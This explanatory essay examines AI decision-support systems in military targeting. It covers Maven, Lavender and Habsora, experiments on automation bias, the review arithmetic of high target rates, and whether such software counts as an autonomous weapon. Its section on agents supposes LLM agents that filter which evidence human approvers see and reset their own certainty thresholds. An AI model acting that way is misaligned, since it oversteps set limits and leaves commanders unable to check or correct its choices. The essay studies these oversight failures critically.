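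Software of this kind is called a decision-support system. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for SIPRI, explains that such a system can describe a situation, predict what may happen or recommend what to do. Nominating a target is a recommendation. The paper places autonomous weapons only in the attack phase of the targeting cycle, whereas decision-support systems can contribute to almost the whole cycle, from drawing up target lists to judging the damage. A decision-support system can therefore affect more of the decisions behind an attack than a Harpy does.

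### Maven, Habsora and Lavender

The American example is the Maven Smart System, named after Project Maven, the Pentagon's first flagship AI programme. It combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets, so it works mostly at the find and fix steps and prepares decisions for the target step. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in an American army corps used it to match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

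*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) notes that Maven now also includes large language models. It mentions Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, and cites reports that American forces attacked about 5,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, 2,000 of them "generated" by Grok. "Generated" could mean anything from discovering a target to retrieving an old one from a database. The figure of 5,000 may also be too high, because a March update from US Central Command, cited by the research centre CSET, gives 5,500 targets for a longer part of the campaign.

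Israel's best-known systems are Habsora, also called the Gospel, and Lavender. Habsora recommends targets from combined intelligence, and people formally authorise the strikes. Lavender marks individuals as suspected militants. A third program, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person is at a particular place. Lavender helps to find targets, and "Where's Daddy?" helps to fix and track them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) mentions reports that decision-support systems have also been central to American and Israeli operations against Iran.

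Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972. It reported that the army had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects. Fortune (2024) explains that the army had previously allowed the assassination of such suspects only after a thorough assessment had found the target to be a senior Hamas operative. In the passage reproduced in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one of Abraham's sources said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". They would spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who had been given a militant's old phone. The army did not require staff to examine the raw intelligence.

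The Israeli military replied that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. An article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE* adds that the army uses AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage, followed by corroboration and review by legal advisers. Both these replies and the account from Abraham's source could be accurate, because the replies describe what the rules require and the source described what people did. The Conversation also mentions an Israeli intelligence source who told another outlet that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

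Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and attribute the results instead to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. One anonymous person's estimate can't establish how long a typical review took. But Kahn and colleagues' explanation doesn't make the reviewer more important. If the accepted level of confidence largely determined who was attacked, then commanders made the main decision when they chose that level, before any particular name came up.

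### What the approver can still change

An approver can refuse a target that software nominates but can't easily notice which targets are missing from the list. If the software ranks 500 possible targets and shows only the top 50, it has excluded the other 450 without human review, even though the 51st might have been equally useful to attack and further from any houses.

The evidence on the screen limits the approver too. American forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, and Woodcock and Dorsey put the dead at at least 157, including 120 schoolchildren. They cite reports that intelligence staff knew parts of the target database were out of date. A former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said in a documentary that records had gone years without review, although the rules required one every three to five years. The analyst also said that staff had completed the full target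 development process for only a small share of Iran's hundreds of thousands of possible targets.

Woodcock and Dorsey argue that software turned an existing error into an attack faster and left people fewer opportunities to catch it. They do not claim that AI mistook the school for a military site. The Pentagon had issued no official statement by mid-July, so the software's exact role remains uncertain. Whatever that role was, an approver who checks a nomination against the database it came from will find that the two agree even when both are wrong.

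Time also limits human review. If the figure of 5,000 targets in 96 hours is right, American forces attacked a new target every 69 seconds on average. Woodcock and Dorsey also report a Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If each target took ten minutes to review, about 167 people would have to be reviewing at any moment. The European general quoted by RUSI wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, which would require 500 hours of review a day at the same pace.

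The number of nominations matters even if the accuracy of the software and the reviewer stays the same. Suppose, for example, that one nomination in ten is wrong, and that a reviewer catches half of the wrong ones and approves all the correct ones.

| Invented figures | Ten nominations a day | A thousand nominations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations | 1 | 100 |
| Wrong nominations the reviewer catches | One every two days | 50 a day |
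| Wrong targets the reviewer approves | One every two days | 50 a day |
| Time for each in an eight-hour day | 48 minutes | 29 seconds |

The human is in the loop in both columns, and a step profile would list the target step as "approval" in both. About 5% of approved targets are wrong in each, but the force now attacks a hundred times as many wrong targets.

The second column is also optimistic, because few people would catch as many errors in 29 seconds as in 48 minutes. A reviewer who caught only one in ten would approve 90 wrong targets a day. Hiring 100 reviewers would allow 48 minutes per target again, but together they would still approve 50 wrong targets a day. To get back to one every two days, they would have to catch 99.5% of the errors, which would be impossible if even a few came from an outdated record that every reviewer relied on.

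### Experiments on wrong advice

Researchers can test how many errors people catch. They call relying too much on a machine "automation bias" and rejecting its good advice "algorithm aversion".

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or enemy. They then received a recommendation from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. By design, about half of the recommendations were wrong.

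The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by looking carefully. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that cadets had an 8.3% chance of following wrong advice and civilians had an 18.2% chance.

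That is much better than the hypothetical reviewer, who misses half of the errors. But the cadets had looked at the aircraft and chosen an answer before they saw any advice. According to Abraham, Lavender's reviewers started with the machine's answer and had little of their own to compare it with. The measure also counts only people who changed their minds, so it presumably leaves out those whose initial mistake the AI confirmed.

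The cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). This is sensible if the description is true, but it also means that what staff hear about a system during their training can affect how often they defer to it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors of this kind with automation that is consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. Better software makes fewer mistakes, but reviewers may be less likely to notice the ones that remain.

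Both groups also failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. The figure is hard to interpret. Only about half of the advice was correct, so the figure probably includes many people who were right from the start and had nothing to change. But rejecting correct advice can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification.

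Australian officer cadets seem to have ignored software labels when deciding whether to shoot. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment in which 81 cadets operated a simulated remote gun. Each cadet watched 12 clips and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, which could be right or wrong, and others had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may partly explain the result, and with so few participants they could have missed a modest effect. The cadets' own judgement was also unreliable. In one set of clips, they did much worse when the person carried a camera instead of a rifle, which means they shot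 people who posed no threat.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is the largest of these studies and the closest to real targeting. Researchers built a replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. When the system explained its recommendations, participants were less averse to them and evaluated them more thoughtfully. One reader of the blog wondered whether participants had behaved differently because they knew they were being studied. Accepting fewer recommendations also does not necessarily mean rejecting the wrong ones.

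These results are good evidence that soldiers do not simply obey software, but weaker evidence about a reviewer with a long queue. The American and Australian cadets judged ten or twelve cases each and could see the object for themselves, whereas nobody can tell from a photograph whether a man belongs to an armed group.

### Software that helps the reviewer

Some tools give a reviewer reasons to refuse an attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Target Workbench, an application whose optional AI detects civilians passing through an area whom staff might otherwise miss. A targeting officer confirms or rejects each detection and can then include it in the check for possible harm to civilians. The Strauss Center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War* (2026) summarises an article in which Megan Ezekannagha argues that AI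 can also improve the validation of targets when an army fires back at enemy artillery.

The more general argument is that machines can free people for the decisions that need them. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of American naval pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the aircraft's computer handles the launch more safely. In targeting, software could sort the data while people spend more time on questions such as whether an attack is lawful. But Kahn thinks having a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, because putting a person in front of a machine doesn't by itself reduce the risk.

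People get that extra time only if the force uses it for review. If software halves the work of preparing a nomination, staff can examine each one for twice as long or process twice as many. An ambition to generate 1,000 targets an hour suggests that they will process more.

A tool that detects civilians can also mislead by missing them, because an officer who sees no warning may assume that the street is empty. Kahn and colleagues could not test for this kind of error because every participant who had a chance to change an answer had first received a recommendation.

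### Agents that gather the evidence

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, considers software agents that would do more of the work before a person sees anything. In such an agent, a large language model breaks a goal into steps, uses other tools to carry them out, checks the results and tries again if necessary. Davidovic is mainly concerned with data fusion, the combining of reports from many sensors into one picture.

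Suppose a commander says there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks the agent to find out which. The agent could compare camera images with radar data, send another drone for a closer look and decide which source to trust when they conflict. It could also use its memory of earlier missions. If tree shade had once made a vehicle look a different colour, the agent might accept a weaker match the next time it saw a similar vehicle under trees. In older systems, people fix in advance how certain the software must be and when it must ask for help. This agent could change the required level of certainty and decide for itself when to ask for help.

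Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents. But in its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon promises to develop agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Davidovic argues that human judgement has to be part of the explanation for why a particular target was hit. On this view, a person's final approval is not enough to meet that requirement if an agent decides which evidence the person sees. Similarly, a police officer might tell a prosecutor that a suspect was seen nearby and owns the right type of gun, but leave out a video that proves the suspect was somewhere else. If the prosecutor then brings the charge, the main explanation for the mistake is what the officer left out. Watching the agent in real time wouldn't solve the problem, because it processes so much that people would need another AI to watch it.

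The analogy is a strong objection to approval by someone who sees only a summary, but commanders have always relied on summaries. The F-16 pilot in Ekelhof's example never saw the compound, and the commander who approved it as a target knew it mostly from a file. If a commander's judgement were worthless because others had filtered the evidence, it would also be worthless when human analysts did the filtering. The argument therefore has to show how an agent differs from an analyst. One difference is that the commander can ask an analyst what was left out, and can hold the analyst responsible for a dishonest answer. An agent could keep a record of the evidence it discarded, but somebody would need time to read it.

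Davidovic concludes that some of these agents are incompatible with the "context-appropriate human judgment and control" that the GGE's December 2025 draft called for. A ban seems unrealistic to Davidovic, who would instead stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it has little effect. Davidovic also recommends that developers test these agents more thoroughly and write some of their limits in ordinary code that the language model does not interpret.

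### Whether such software belongs in the classification

If human approval can mean so little, perhaps the software and the weapon it directs should together count as autonomous. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reject the assumption that these systems merely assist human decisions. They conclude from the reported Israeli cases that such software increasingly identifies, selects and nominates targets, and that this could limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement. They want regulators to consider more than autonomous weapons. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, similarly argue that people can keep formal authority while time pressure, limited attention and opaque software leave them little influence. They would extend the requirement of meaningful human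 control to decision support.

The opposing view is that software that applies no force is not a weapon. The ICRC blog post *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024) is highly critical of such software, but still distinguishes systems that propose targets to people from weapons that engage targets on their own. Under the GGE's text of September 2026, a system counts as an autonomous weapon only if it identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention, and approving each target is an intervention. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) also treats intelligence processing, target nomination and autonomous weapons as cases that need separate assessment.

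There are practical reasons to distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems. A definition based on influence would have no obvious limit, because maps, databases and human intelligence officers also influence which targets a commander approves. The two kinds of system also cause harm differently, as Blanchard and Bruun point out. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas somebody has to believe a decision-support system's mistake and act on it before an attack happens.

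Blanchard and Bruun nevertheless think the distinction can fail in practice. The Patriot air defence system has one mode in which it waits for an operator to engage a target and another in which it fires by itself. Some experimental programmes connect decision-support software to fire-control systems so that it can automatically direct a weapon towards a target. And if operators passively approve whatever the software recommends, it becomes what Blanchard and Bruun call a "de facto" autonomous weapon.

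The classification has legal consequences. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. Blanchard and Bruun note that this requirement clearly covers autonomous weapons, but it is less certain how it applies to decision-support software. The ICRC thinks such software needs a review if it is built into a weapon platform or influences how armed forces use weapons. On that view, much targeting software would need a review even if it isn't classified as an autonomous weapon.

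*When algorithms go to war*, by the campaign group PAX, calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons and a separate moratorium on AI in the use of force, including in decision-support systems, until there are rules and safeguards. Some limits also depend on the companies that supply the software. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) describes how a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in February 2026 became a public confrontation over who sets the limits for AI in war.

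It seems right to leave most decision-support software out of the definition of an autonomous weapon, but "human in the loop" is misleading if it suggests that somebody has checked the target independently. Cases in which approval has become automatic are harder to classify. An armed force could look for them by adding known false nominations to the queue during exercises and counting how many its reviewers reject. If the reviewers approved nearly all the false nominations, removing the reviewers would hardly change which targets the force attacked. There would then be a good case for treating the software and the weapon it directs as one autonomous system.
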